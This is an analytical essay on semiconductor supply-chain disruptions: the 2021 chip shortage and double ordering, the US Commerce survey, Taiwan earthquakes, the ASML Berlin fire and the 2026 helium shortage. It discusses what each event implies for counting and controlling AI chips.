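In August 2022, Wei said that a 50-cent radio chip was holding up the production of $50,000 cars and that ASML was struggling to obtain $10 chips for its EUV machines, Bloomberg reported. Each of those machines costs around $175 million. Wei did not name the carmakers, and the company he led was building new plants for older chips and might soon charge more for them. But other companies described the same problem. Applied Materials, another maker of chipmaking equipment, could not get enough chips to build its machines. Nvidia could not make as many data-center products as it wanted, because it lacked support chips such as power converters and transceivers.

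A carmaker would pay ten times as much for a 50-cent chip, but if every suitable production line is full, a higher price mostly moves the shortage to another buyer. Fabs also needed new machines to make more chips, but the equipment makers were short of the chips that go into those machines.

The Nvidia case means that a list of single points of failure for AI hardware has to include more than logic dies, memory and packaging, because a missing power converter can keep a finished AI chip out of service. But power converters, like silicon wafers, go into all kinds of electronics, so they would be no use for counting AI chips. They would also be a poor way to control access. Restricting ordinary converters would affect thousands of other products, and a determined buyer could probably redesign a circuit board around a different converter sooner than it could replace an advanced logic die.

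### Orders stopped measuring demand

In a shortage, buyers have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose ten buyers each need 100 chips a week, and the only fab that makes them can supply 900, which it divides in proportion to orders. If every buyer orders 100, each gets 90. If one buyer orders 200, total orders rise to 1,100. That buyer gets about 164 chips and the others get about 82 each, so they soon double their orders too. Each buyer then gets 90 again, but orders exceed supply by 1,100 chips a week when the real shortfall is 100.

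In September 2021, US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo described allegations that some companies were buying two or three times the chips they needed (Leonard 2021, *White House weighs invoking defense law to get chip data*). Suppliers complained that they could no longer tell what demand was, while customers complained that suppliers promised one quantity and delivered half. Investors worried that the industry's record sales included a great deal of panic buying and that a crash would follow once customers had filled their warehouses.

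"Double ordering" covers two practices that affect records differently. A buyer may place the same order with two suppliers and later cancel one, which inflates the order books but not the number of chips delivered. Or the buyer may accept both deliveries and store the chips it does not need. Shipment records would include the stored chips, but an estimate based on the products on sale would miss them.

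TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, told TIME that more chips were going into factories than were coming out in products. He concluded that people were "definitely accumulating chips who-knows-where in the supply chain." If deliveries exceed use, someone's stock must be growing. Liu had his staff compare several sources of data to work out which customers really needed chips and which were stockpiling them, and TSMC then delayed some orders from valued customers. It had not needed to do this before.

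Carmakers were blaming TSMC at the time, so Liu had an interest in pointing to stockpiles. The gap he found also does not prove hoarding. A car that is unfinished because it lacks one chip may already contain hundreds of others, which count as delivered but not as sold. Slow shipping has the same effect. TSMC could tell from the comparison that chips were piling up, but it needed information about particular customers to find out where and why.

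TSMC was well placed to question its customers because it makes more than half of the world's made-to-order chips, and a customer that refused to explain itself could lose its place in the queue. But TSMC had a limited view of the buyers further down the supply chain. When carmakers demanded priority, Liu told them, "You are my customer's customer's customer." Some carmakers have since tried to shorten that chain. Ford formed a partnership with the chipmaker GlobalFoundries, and General Motors made similar arrangements with seven chip producers.

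### The Commerce Department's survey

The US government tried to collect the missing information itself. On September 24, 2021, it published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notice of Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply* (2021), which gave companies until November 8 to answer. The notice was addressed to chip designers, manufacturers, packagers, distributors, suppliers of materials and equipment, and chip users, both American and foreign. The request was in effect a trial of supply-chain accounting, although it was meant to relieve a shortage and did not single out AI chips.

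The questions were detailed. For the products with the largest backlogs, the department asked sellers for:

- sales in the past month, and where the chips were made and packaged;
- the top three customers, with each one's share of sales;
- stocks of finished, unfinished and incoming goods, though for top products generally;
- the method of sharing out chips when demand exceeded capacity.

Buyers had to name the chips that were hardest to get and state how many they had bought in 2019 and 2021. They also had to estimate how many they would buy over the next six months if there were no production constraints, and how many they expected to receive. The department could use these two estimates to try to work out real demand despite the inflated orders. Another question asked what share of orders went through distributors.

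Companies could mark answers as confidential if they also filed a public version, but people in Taiwan and South Korea still feared that the United States was asking for trade secrets. A source quoted by eeNews Analog warned that a leak of all the requested data would make it easy for a client to choose one chipmaker over another. Much the same worry had kept Toyota's suppliers from naming their own sources.

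Answering was voluntary, but Raimondo threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that gives the president broad powers over industry. The department said it might make the request compulsory depending on the number and quality of the answers, according to Reuters' *U.S. says firms may meet chip data request* (2021). Raimondo also called the head of every major chip producer, and they all promised to comply.

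They sent less than the department had asked for. TSMC included no information about particular customers. Bloomberg's *All Major Chipmakers Pledge to Give U.S. Requested Data* reports that Samsung also left out its customers, citing its contracts, and said it had consulted the department first. SK Hynix submitted data in a form it considered compatible with its clients' trust. These three companies make most of the logic dies and much of the memory in today's AI chips, so their refusal matters more for compute accounting than a car-chip maker's would.

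Japanese officials had no power to compel anyone either, but their requests after the Naka fire seem to have been more successful. They were asking equipment makers to sell machines a little sooner, which was little trouble for those companies. The Commerce Department was asking chipmakers for their most sensitive commercial information and promised nothing specific in return.

Tom's Hardware's *Government Survey* reports that the department received 164 responses, including some from nearly every major chip producer. The department published a summary in January 2022. Buyers' median demand for the chips they highlighted was as much as 17 percent higher in 2021 than in 2019, and supply had not kept up. The main bottleneck was fab capacity, and respondents did not expect the shortage to end within six months. Swanson and Edmondson (2022) reported in *Commerce Dept survey uncovers ‘alarming’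 chip shortages in the US* that some chips took twice as long to obtain as before, in some cases as long as a year.

The department listed microcontrollers, analog chips and optoelectronic chips (used in sensors and switches) as examples of scarce products, made with 40- to 800-nanometer processes. These processes are much older than the 5- or 3-nanometer ones used for leading AI chips. The list was probably the most useful result, because the government could see from it which chip markets had shortages.

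The most quoted result was that users' median stock of the hardest-to-get chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5. The department pointed out that a stoppage of two or three weeks at a foreign plant could now close an American factory that had three to five days of chips. Such a factory would lose between 9 and 18 days of production by the formula from the first section, whereas one with 40 days of stock would lose none.

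### What a voluntary survey could establish

The fall in stocks was very large and fits what carmakers were experiencing, so there is little reason to doubt that many users were close to running out. But the figure is a median for only 25 users, according to Knight, and for 160 components that companies had identified as the hardest to buy, according to Electronic Design. It does not estimate how many days the United States as a whole could have kept going on its stocks. Companies in trouble may also have been more likely to respond, and the figure was four months old when the department published it in January.

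A median can also miss hoarders. If three of the 25 users had each held a year's supply, the median would hardly have moved. Asia Business Daily's *Inventory Drops to 5 Days* reported that the survey found no evidence of hoarding, but that is weak evidence that there was none. A company with a large stockpile could decline to answer, and if it did answer, it would have had no reason to list the stockpiled chip as one it could not get.

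To detect double ordering, the department would have had to match each buyer's orders with the sellers' records of the same orders. TSMC and Samsung withheld the customer data needed for this. Even full answers would have left gaps, because the notice asked for three customers per product, and a large customer may be a distributor with hundreds of buyers of its own. As far as the department's published account of its method shows, nobody inspected warehouses or checked the reported stocks against shipping records. Mandatory reporting by chip factories would address refusals to provide data, but it would not show what happens to a chip after its first sale.

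The department had a political interest in the results too, because it used them to argue for $52 billion in subsidies for American chip production. Many of the chipmakers that answered stood to benefit from those subsidies. The department's figures on how full the fabs were came from the Semiconductor Industry Association, the chipmakers' lobby group. The shortage was real, but respondents had a reason to describe it as a lack of fabs, and the department had a reason to agree.

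A voluntary survey can therefore show which products are scarce and roughly how scarce they are, because companies that need help will readily explain why. It is much worse at establishing what each company holds, which is what a count of AI chips needs, because the companies with the most to hide are the most likely to leave those questions blank.

### Brokers, hoards and counterfeits

Buyers that could not get chips from their usual suppliers looked elsewhere. Raimondo told The New York Times that some chief executives personally searched the world for a small number of crucial chips. Other buyers turned to brokers, who resell chips they have bought from manufacturers, distributors or companies with a surplus. Respondents to the survey reported unusually high prices for chips sold by brokers, and the department said it would investigate.

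A broker can help in a shortage by moving chips from a company that has too many to one whose assembly line is about to stop. But after the sale, the manufacturer's records still show the first buyer as the holder, and unless each later seller reports the transfer, nobody can trace the chip any further. High prices make this worse, because anyone who bought more than they needed can profit by quietly selling the rest.

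Counterfeits are a related danger. A buyer that has lost contact with the original manufacturer has more trouble verifying that a part is genuine, and a desperate buyer may check less carefully. Electronic Design ran its article on the survey in a series called "Chip Shortages and Counterfeits," so the trade evidently saw a connection. However, the department's published results contain no figures on counterfeit parts, and favorable conditions alone do not show that counterfeits were common.

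The 2021 shortage suggests that a register of AI chips should count units as they leave the factory, each with a serial number, rather than rely on orders, which can double without a single additional chip being made. A count of shipments would stay accurate during panic buying and would include chips stored in warehouses. Tracking ownership would require a second record that followed each resale, and resellers have the most money to gain by staying out of that record during a shortage.

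## Earthquakes in Taiwan and a fire at ASML

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced logic dies in Taiwan, where large earthquakes are frequent, and its most advanced fabs depend on EUV machines from ASML. No other company could soon replace TSMC or ASML. Yet three earthquakes in Taiwan and a fire in Berlin did less harm to the world's chip supply than the 2021 shortage. TSMC's engineering helped limit the damage, but the company was also lucky in where the earthquakes struck.

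### From ten days to three

On September 21, 1999, a magnitude 7.6 earthquake in the mountains of central Taiwan killed more than 2,400 people. Most of Taiwan's chipmakers had their fabs in the Hsinchu Science Park, about 100 kilometers to the north. The park suffered only minor physical damage, but the earthquake damaged power lines through a substation at Chungliao and blacked out central and northern Taiwan, according to Moody's (2024), which models disasters for insurers. The park lost about $400 million in eight days, 95 percent of it from business interruption.

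That day, TSMC (1999) announced that it had enough standby power to shut its machines down in an orderly way but needed the grid to make chips. Two days later it had a quarter of its normal supply, enough for the exhaust fans, some air conditioning and part of the water purification. TSMC reported that engineers powered the machines in turn to check each one. Full power returned on the fifth day.

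The disruption could have lasted longer. *Initial Inspection Shows No Apparent Damage To Fabs After Earthquake* (1999), from UMC, another Taiwanese chipmaker, reported that the government had decided to restore power to the public first. The state power company then gave the science park and other critical sites priority when it rationed electricity. Newspapers had quoted TSMC's president as expecting a much longer disruption, but TSMC explained that this was the worst case, if it did not get full power in time.

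On September 28, TSMC said that it had cleared 90 percent of its machines for production, but it expected wafer moves, the number of processing steps completed, to reach only 80 percent by the end of the month. Wafer moves passed 90 percent ten days after the earthquake, according to TSMC's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Ltd. Announces Third Quarter Results* (1999). Semiconductor Digest put TSMC's wafer production at 90 percent on the eighth day, which seems to be a misreading.

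TSMC at first expected to scrap 28,000 wafers and lose NT$2.8 billion in sales, about 13 days of sales at that quarter's rate. At its average price of NT$38,000 a wafer, the scrapped wafers would account for well over a third of the lost sales, so TSMC would have lost more sales from idle machines than from scrapped wafers. It later lowered its estimate to 23,000 scrapped wafers, and it still shipped a record number of wafers that quarter.

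The earthquake of April 3, 2024, off Hualien on the east coast, was Taiwan's strongest since 1999. TSMC said in its *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024) that more than 70 percent of its machines had recovered within 10 hours and all of them by the end of the third day. The power stayed on, and the EUV machines were not damaged.

On January 21, 2025, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck Chiayi in southern Taiwan. It released roughly a sixteenth as much energy as the 2024 earthquake but cost TSMC more, partly because it struck closer to the company's southern fabs. Sensors at Fab 18 in Tainan, where TSMC makes 3- and 5-nanometer chips, recorded about 0.11 g (11 percent of the acceleration of gravity), according to Kuo and Li's *Southern Taiwan Earthquake Disrupts Semiconductor Production*. The 2024 earthquake shook Taiwan's science parks at 0.07 to 0.1 g, according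 to Lee's *Taiwan 403 Earthquake* (2024), a review for the insurance broker Lockton.

| | September 1999 | April 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 7.6 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| Power at TSMC | Full supply back on day 5 | No outage | No outage |
| Machines | Some needed repair | No damage to critical machines | Stopped for checks and recalibration |
| Wafers scrapped | About 23,000 | Number not published | Number not published |
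| TSMC's recovery | Over 90% of wafer moves after 10 days | All machines within 3 days | Normal production within a few days |
| Stated loss | NT$381 million, including a power cut in July | About NT$3 billion after insurance | About NT$5.3 billion after insurance |

TSMC's annual report gives the losses for 2024 and 2025, each equal to about half a day of the company's revenue at the time. TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025) gives the recovery time for 2025.

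TSMC (2025) said only that it had scrapped "a certain number of wafers." Tom's Hardware's *Earthquake may have affected 20,000 TSMC wafers* repeated a press estimate of up to 20,000. If TSMC scrapped 20,000, its loss was about $8,000 a wafer, which is plausible for unfinished wafers after an insurance payment. The missing number matters for counting AI chips from factory records, because a scrapped wafer uses silicon but produces no chips.

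### What TSMC changed, and what the grid explains

In 1999 few Taiwanese contract chipmakers had bolted their machines to the floor, and an industry team found that most of the cleanroom damage was in rooms that did not meet the industry's own guidelines. TSMC's *Earthquake Continuity Plans Surpassing Legal Requirements* lists what the company did next:

- In 2000 it anchored its equipment with new fittings and raised the earthquake standard for new buildings by up to 25 percent above the legal requirement, and by 50 percent for parts such as ceilings and pipes.
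- In 2008 it put dampers in a new fab, which reduced shaking by 15 to 20 percent.
- In 2012 it set new fabs in Tainan on floating piles, which reduced shaking by 25 percent.
- It began mounting furnaces on isolation platforms in 2013 and set up an early-warning system in 2015.

Restarting became more routine too. Almost all Taiwanese fabs now have sensors that shut off dangerous gases and chemicals in an earthquake, and TSMC has trained 180 employees as earthquake guards and holds regular drills. Some improvements were simple. When an earthquake struck Tainan in 2016, many wafer carts tipped over because workers had locked their wheels. Lockton's tests showed that carts were safer with the brakes off.

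Backup power has changed the least since 1999. Lee writes that a fab's generators are meant for exhaust fans, lighting and fire protection, roughly what they powered then. TSMC helped set up a joint emergency project for the Hsinchu park in 2018, and its *Integrating Research Resources from Industry, Government and Academia to Strengthen Seismic Resistance* mentions a power-cut exercise. But the grid did not fail at TSMC's fabs in 2024 or 2025, so neither earthquake tested these preparations.

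The 1999 blackout probably explains most of the improvement from ten days to three, because the two recoveries look fairly similar without it. In 1999 UMC estimated that it would need three to five days to return to full production once it had power, and TSMC took about five days after full power returned to reach 90 percent of its wafer moves.

The 2024 earthquake was also a weak test of the anchors. Lee estimates that a machine starts to slide at about 0.2 g, and most cleanroom floors stayed below about 0.15 g, so even a badly anchored machine would usually have stayed in place. In one fab, however, steel covers had blocked the gaps that let a raised floor move. That floor shook at nearly 0.4 g, while nearby cleanrooms stayed below 0.15 g, and the shaking broke wafers and damaged several machines.

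In 2024, as in 1999, the weakest parts were the quartz tubes that hold wafers inside tall furnaces, because they crack easily. UMC had to replace broken tubes in 1999, and in 2024 some companies found damage in more than 60 percent of their furnaces. Replacing a few tubes takes days, but Lee expects that an earthquake that shook the science parks at 0.35 g or more could lengthen the wait for quartz parts to between 6 and 18 months. Such an earthquake could also overturn machines, flood cleanrooms and destroy stored wafers.

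Such an earthquake is possible, since one of magnitude 7.1 struck 20 kilometers from the city of Hsinchu in 1935. Moody's cites an estimate from 2000 that a strong earthquake near the park would stop production for months and cost more than $10 billion. The industry was much smaller then, so the cost would probably be far higher today.

### The fire in Berlin

A fire broke out during the night of January 2, 2022, in ASML's Berlin factory, which makes wafer tables, clamps, mirror blocks and other parts for its lithography machines. ASML had bought the factory's owner, Berliner Glas, in 2020 (ASML, 2022). The fire burned part of one production building, and smoke reached part of the building next door (eeNews Europe, *ASML fire hits EUV lithography production*).

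ASML soon restarted production of components for its older deep-ultraviolet machines. The fire did more serious damage to the area that makes the wafer clamp, which holds the wafer in place inside an EUV machine. ASML said it was still working out how to limit the effect on EUV customers, both in its output of new machines and in its field service.

Later that month ASML said it could manage the consequences "without significant impact on our system output for 2022," Data Center Dynamics (DCD) reported, and forecast sales growth of around 20 percent. The output statement was a forecast made within weeks of the fire, so it is weaker evidence than a count of machines delivered. It also concerned new machines and did not mention service.

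ASML had planned to ship 55 EUV machines that year and estimated that a modern logic fab needs 9 to 18, according to Tom's Hardware's *Fire at ASML Could Disrupt EUV Fab Tool Supply*. A year's output could therefore equip about three to six logic fabs if memory makers took none. If the fire had stopped deliveries for six months, chipmakers would have had to delay the equivalent of two or three new fabs, but TSMC would have kept making chips with the machines it already had.

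Similarly, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake in Kumamoto, in southern Japan, stopped two Tokyo Electron sites in July 2026, according to *日本熊本县地震致多家半导体工厂停工*, a Xinhua news agency report by Lan and Li (2026). The company makes about 90 percent of the world's coater/developers, which apply photoresist to wafers and develop it, according to a chart by Smith, a chip distributor. Smith lists no other site that could make them, but expected a halt of less than two weeks to have little effect on the building of new fabs. Yu (2026), in *Kumamoto quake hits electronics cluster, but impact remains concentrated in inspection-related stoppages*, found that factories in the area had stopped mainly for safety checks.

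### Losing new machines and losing service

A halt in deliveries limits how fast chipmakers can grow, but their existing output gradually falls if they can't get parts and service. Suppose a chipmaker has 100 EUV machines and expects two more each month. If deliveries stop for six months, it will have 100 machines instead of 112, and its output will stay level.

Suppose that ASML also stops sending parts and engineers, and that each month 5 percent of the working machines develop a fault the chipmaker can't repair alone. After six months, about 74 of the 100 machines would still be running (0.95⁶ × 100). The 5 percent is invented, and the real rate would depend on the chipmaker's stock of parts and the skill of its engineers. The chipmaker could also take parts from broken machines to keep others working, but output would keep falling until service resumed.

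The earthquakes in Taiwan show how much fabs depend on help from their equipment suppliers. After the 2024 earthquake, chipmakers had to shut down many lithography machines to recalibrate their optics. After the 1999 earthquake, suppliers' teams stayed at TSMC to check and repair equipment, and UMC said it would have had difficulty recovering so quickly without its suppliers. Without service, a fab would lose output in normal times and take longer to recover from an earthquake. Export limits on lithography machines therefore affect fabs that already have them only if the limits also cover parts and service.

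### A long outage, a blockade or a war

None of these events involved a long outage, a blockade or a war. TSMC's slowest recovery took about ten days, and customers hardly noticed because the company could make up much of the lost production later. Catching up was fairly easy in 2024 for fabs that made older chips, because they were using only 50 to 80 percent of their capacity. A fab already running at full capacity to meet demand for AI chips has much less room to catch up.

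The quick recoveries also depended on open borders. Within two days of the 1999 earthquake, Taiwan's customs offices and freight companies were working and TSMC was shipping finished products. A blockade could stop chips from leaving and fuel, chemicals, spare parts and foreign engineers from arriving, even if every fab remained intact. A war could destroy the fabs as well. In either case, how long the stoppage lasted would depend on governments and armies, so TSMC's recovery times after earthquakes are almost no help in predicting it.

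### How much could be made outside Taiwan

If Taiwan's production stopped for months, the rest of the world could replace little of it. Lee cites a US International Trade Commission figure that Taiwan has about 92 percent of the world's most advanced chip production. That figure predates volume production at TSMC's first fab in Arizona, so Taiwan's share has probably fallen.

In April 2024, TSMC expected its first Arizona fab, which uses a 4-nanometer process, to begin volume production in the first half of 2025. It planned to start production at a second fab, for 3- and 2-nanometer chips, in 2028, and at a third, for 2-nanometer or more advanced chips, by the end of the decade. TSMC may have changed the later dates since. Its first fab in Japan uses 12- to 28-nanometer processes, which are too old for leading AI chips.

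Packaging limits the total further. Akimitsu's concentration score of 8,100 for advanced packaging implies that one company has about 90 percent of the market. All of TSMC's own CoWoS plants were still in Taiwan in October 2025. On these rough figures, factories outside Taiwan could finish at most about a tenth of the world's leading AI chips, and fewer at first because designers would have to rework their chips for a rival's process.

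## The loss of Qatar's helium in 2026

In late February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and within days the world lost Qatar's helium, about 30 percent of the global supply. Taiwan and South Korea bought most of their helium from Qatar. Every chip fab uses helium and none has a good substitute, so many people expected chip production to fall. By late 2026 helium cost much more, but the large chipmakers that commented publicly reported little or no effect on their production.

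### What helium does in a fab

Helium carries heat away quickly and reacts with almost nothing. During etching, a fab blows it across the back of the wafer to keep the temperature constant, as Chan explains in *Iran war cut off helium from Qatar* (2026). Helium also cools EUV machines, cools wafers while the fab implants impurities, and carries reactive chemicals to the wafer when the fab deposits thin films, according to Tom's Hardware's *The global helium shortage is a direct threat*. Engineers also use it to find leaks in vacuum chambers, because its atoms slip through holes too small for other gases. The president of Polar Semiconductor, a chipmaker in Minnesota, estimated that 40 to 50 percent of the machines in a fab use helium, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN.

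Other unreactive gases, such as neon, could replace helium for some purposes, but they are less efficient and far more expensive, according to Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026). Fabs can buy less helium by recycling it, but they still need it.

Helium is also hard to stockpile. Producers separate it from natural gas, chill it to a liquid and ship it in insulated containers that cost about $1 million each. After 35 to 48 days, the liquid starts to warm, turns to gas and escapes through the containers' valves, so a fab can't keep a long-term reserve in them. Gas suppliers can store much larger amounts underground, but the world has only three large salt caverns for helium, in Texas, Germany and Russia, according to Petroni and Orru's *Why the Middle East Helium Supply Shock Didn't Hit Chip Makers*.

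### How the supply failed

Qatar produced about 63 million cubic meters of helium in 2025, a third of the world's 190 million. All of it came from Ras Laffan, the world's largest plant for liquefied natural gas. Qatar's state energy company stopped production there on March 2 because of Iranian attacks, and Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which Qatar's helium reaches the open sea. The closure stranded about 200 of the special containers used to ship helium.

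More strikes hit Ras Laffan in mid-March. The company reported damage that would take years to repair and cut its annual helium exports by 14 percent. That is about 9 million cubic meters, or 5 percent of world production, so most of the 30 percent loss came from the halted plant and the closed strait. Recovery time therefore depended more on the war than on repairs. According to Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026), helium consultant Phil Kornbluth thought in October that the shortage would probably end at once if the strait opened.

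Kornbluth was probably too optimistic. Krugel (2026), in *Helium demand balloons as Mideast supplies deflate*, cited an estimate that repairs would take three to five years and quoted an analyst who doubted that Qatar would fully restart until it believed the strait was safe. By October some production and shipping had resumed, according to CFi.CN, but traffic was far below its prewar level.

*Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Taiwan bought nearly 88 percent of its imported rare gases, the group that includes helium, from Qatar in 2025, the year before the war, up from 46 percent four years earlier. South Korea bought 64.7 percent of its helium from Qatar, according to TrendForce. This was a particular danger for AI chips because Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's HBM, a stacked memory that takes a lot of helium to produce, as TrendForce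 noted. Taiwan's dependence on Qatar grew even though anyone could have found it in trade statistics, whereas Toyota had discovered its dependence on one microcontroller plant only after the plant stopped.

Other governments then restricted their own helium exports. Russia imposed temporary export controls in April (St. John, 2026, *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*). US and EU sanctions already barred Russian helium, and Russia's Amur plant, which was supposed to meet up to a quarter of world demand, was running far below capacity.

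On July 10 China restricted helium exports with immediate effect. Hsiao's *China's temporary helium export ban* (2026) interpreted this as a sign that Beijing expected the trouble in the Middle East to last. The restrictions probably had little direct effect on fabs elsewhere, because China has only a small share of the world helium market (TrendForce, *China Curbs Helium Exports Amid Global Supply Risks*, 2026).

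### Why the fabs kept running

Estimates of chipmakers' helium stocks differed widely. One consultant thought they could store about six weeks' supply, while Smith, the chip distributor, estimated that the major companies' stocks would last from under one month to six months. TSMC had more than two months' stock, and the Taiwanese memory maker Winbond usually kept one to two quarters' worth of critical gases, according to TrendForce. In April, Axios' *Iran war deflates critical helium production supplies* (2026) reported that South Korea had enough until at least June.

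Stocks alone could not have covered a disruption that was still going on in November. Suppose TSMC held 60 days of helium and bought 88 percent of its supply from Qatar, as Taiwan as a whole did. Containers already at sea would have kept arriving for perhaps four weeks after March 2. The stock would then have lasted 60 ÷ 0.88, or about 68 days, until early June. TSMC was probably less exposed because it had several suppliers, but Taiwan clearly needed helium from elsewhere by the summer.

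Most of the new supply seems to have come from the United States, the largest producer. By mid-July, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan were getting more of their helium and related gases from there than from anywhere else (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*). CFi.CN reported in October that US helium exports had risen 70 percent since the start of the war. If US suppliers replaced so much of Ras Laffan's helium within months, Tom's Hardware can hardly have been right to describe the plant as one of only two in the world able to produce helium pure enough for chips.

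Part of the American supply came from storage. Air Products, a large gas supplier, drew on its cavern in Beaumont, Texas. Linde, the largest industrial-gas company, had opened another cavern there in 2025 with room for more than 3 billion cubic feet, or 85 million cubic meters. If full, it would hold more helium than Qatar produced in 2025, but Linde has not published how much it held when the war began.

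Recycling reduced the amount of helium the fabs had to buy. TSMC recovers 80 to 90 percent of the helium it uses, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update*, and Samsung has a recycling system too. A fab that recovers 85 percent buys 15 liters for every 100 it uses, so its suppliers need far fewer containers, which were the scarcest item in the first months.

Producers outside Qatar made about 127 million cubic meters of helium a year. An analyst at Moody's told Petroni and Orru that chip companies use about a quarter of all helium, or 48 million cubic meters. Krugel puts the share at 10 to 15 percent, or 19 to 29 million. On either estimate, the remaining producers made more than twice what the world's fabs needed, so chipmakers could keep running as long as other buyers went without.

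Helium is a tiny part of the cost of a chip, and the Moody's analyst thought chipmakers' profit margins let them pay more for it than nearly anyone else. Suppliers also rationed in chipmakers' favor. According to Kornbluth, they allocate helium by importance in a shortage, and chipmaking and medicine come first. So chipmakers, which had no substitute for helium in their fabs, could still get it from outside Qatar, at the expense of less profitable users.

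### Warnings and measured effects

The warnings continued for months. In March Tom's Hardware wrote that fabs were weeks away from feeling the shortage. In June Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, called helium an overlooked bottleneck for AI chips (Zafar, 2026, *Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Warned Helium Could Choke AI Chips in June*). In October one consultant told Marketplace that a worse shortage would mean no new iPhones or data centers. None of these three predictions included a figure for lost chips.

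Helium's spot price, which buyers without long-term contracts pay, had doubled by late March and tripled by mid-October, according to CBS News' *Helium in short supply as Iran war continues* (2026). In October helium sold for $600 to $1,200 per thousand cubic feet, still below an earlier peak of more than $2,000. Most chipmakers paid less than the spot price, because spot sales make up only about 2 percent of the market in normal times. Nippon Sanso, Japan's largest industrial-gas supplier, raised its helium prices by an average of just over 30 percent from July, according to DIGITIMES's *China moves to build helium reserve* (2026).

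The price of imported helium in China fell from 95 to 105 yuan per cubic meter on October 19 to 90 to 95 yuan on November 30, according to two reports from the finance site CNFOL. Chinese-made helium was cheaper, at 70 to 76 yuan, but its price had risen by 10 yuan since mid-November. Because the export ban kept Chinese helium in the country, these prices are a poor guide to supply in Taiwan or South Korea.

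Marketplace reported in November that one of Polar Semiconductor's three helium suppliers had restricted deliveries to the chipmaker. Polar is a small company, and its experience suggests that the largest chipmakers' confident statements don't apply to the whole industry.

Those statements also vary in strength. In June Infineon reported that the shortage had not affected its production, and STMicroelectronics reported no effect on its operations. Both are European companies that make few of the parts in an AI chip. TSMC said only that it did not expect any significant impact. SK Hynix said in March that there was "almost no chance" it would be affected, but no shortage could have reached it by then. That month, Samsung and SK Hynix declined to answer questions about their inventories. Ten weeks into the disruption, TechInsights found that earlier reports of limited stocks at the two companies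 did not seem correct.

The June statements came while Qatar was preparing to resume gas shipments and American and Iranian officials were negotiating a peace agreement. The disruption then lasted at least five more months, so year-end reports from TSMC and the memory makers would be better evidence. In November Sophia Hayes, a chemist at Washington University in St. Louis, told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company closing a plant. She would probably have heard of a large closure, but perhaps not of a fab that processed 3 percent fewer wafers. These reports make a large loss of AI chips or memory unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

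A shortage can also change which chips a fab makes. S&P Global's *Helium supply risk re-emerges as a strategic threat to advanced semiconductor manufacturing* described this as a greater risk than a shutdown, because chipmakers would give scarce capacity to their most profitable products. An analyst at Bloomberg Economics also expected them to favor AI chips over consumer ones. Such a shift would be hard to detect, since AI demand was already drawing capacity away from consumer products before the war. If it happened, the shortage reduced the supply of phone and game chips but barely affected the supply of AI chips.

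Data centers also need helium for their hard drives. Most drives of 10 terabytes or more contain it, because disks spin with less drag in helium than in air. Western Digital, a leading maker, had already sold all the drives it could produce in 2026, and nearly 90% of its hard-drive revenue came from cloud companies. A shortage of drives could delay a data center that had all its AI chips, as a shortage of power converters did in 2022.

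### The American listing

On October 23 the US Department of Energy added helium to its list of critical materials, which gives producers better access to federal financing and commits the government to closer monitoring. Audrey Robertson, an assistant secretary of energy, told the Associated Press that helium "could be a single point of failure."

But losing a third of world supply did not stop chip production, because fabs found more helium in time. The United States itself is a better candidate than Qatar. It produced about 81 million cubic meters in 2025, nearly two-thirds of the supply that remained after Qatar's was mostly cut off.

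The US government had been less concerned about helium a few years earlier. The US Geological Survey put it on its critical-minerals list in 2018 but dropped it in 2022 because it thought the domestic supply was secure. Congress had ordered the sale of the national helium reserve in Texas, and the government completed it in 2024, two years before the war. A new plant in Wyoming may add to production, but companies planning helium projects elsewhere have trouble raising money because they have no revenue yet.

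### Two earlier scares

The loss of Ukrainian neon caused similar fears in 2022. Neon makes up most of the gas in the lasers of the older deep-ultraviolet lithography machines. Two Ukrainian companies, Ingas in Mariupol and Cryoin in Odesa, supplied roughly half of the world's chip-grade neon, and both stopped production when Russia invaded. Estimates of chipmakers' stocks ranged from weeks to months. Prices rose to many times their earlier level, but the major chipmakers kept producing. Russian forces captured Mariupol that May, so the industry could not wait for Ingas to recover. Other producers, particularly in China, supplied more.

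South Korea responded by looking for other suppliers and starting to produce such gases at home, according to Tom's Hardware. This works better for neon than for helium, because any country with large air-separation plants can extract neon from the air, whereas commercial helium comes from a few gas fields. That may be why South Korea still bought almost two-thirds of its helium from Qatar in 2025.

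The quartz scare of 2024 was much shorter. Wafer makers melt silicon in crucibles of extremely pure quartz, and by most estimates two companies, Sibelco and The Quartz Corp, produce 70 to 90 percent of the world's supply at Spruce Pine in North Carolina. Both stopped work in late September when Hurricane Helene flooded the town. Sibelco found only minor damage to its plants and resumed production about two weeks later. The Quartz Corp expected its own safety stocks and those further down the supply chain to prevent a shortage, and wafer production continued without obvious interruption.

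Quartz is probably the most worrying of the three materials. Spruce Pine's share of the quartz supply is more than twice Qatar's share of helium, and the two-week disruption was too short to show how long stocks would last or how quickly another mine could replace Spruce Pine. A flood that destroyed the processing plants could stop production for much longer.

### Why helium can't be used to count or control AI chips

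If a government cut off a fab's helium to stop it from making AI chips, it would stop all of the fab's production. The fab uses the same gas to etch wafers for phone processors, car chips and AI chips, and the gas supplier does not control which machines receive it. Cutting the supply to a whole country would also deprive hospitals and laboratories of helium.

A partial cut would be even less suitable, because AI chips would be among the last products to suffer. Their makers can outbid almost everyone else for the remaining helium, and a chipmaker without enough for all its products would keep making the most profitable ones. A government that halved a country's helium supply might therefore force balloon shops to close, delay MRI scans and reduce the output of cheap chips before it reduced AI chip production.

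The United States could still do great harm by refusing to export helium while Qatar's supply is cut off. Taiwan, South Korea and Japan depend on American helium more than they did before the war, so it may be a temporary chokepoint. But withholding it would threaten whole chip industries, including those of these three American partners. China, the main target of US chip controls, produces some helium of its own.

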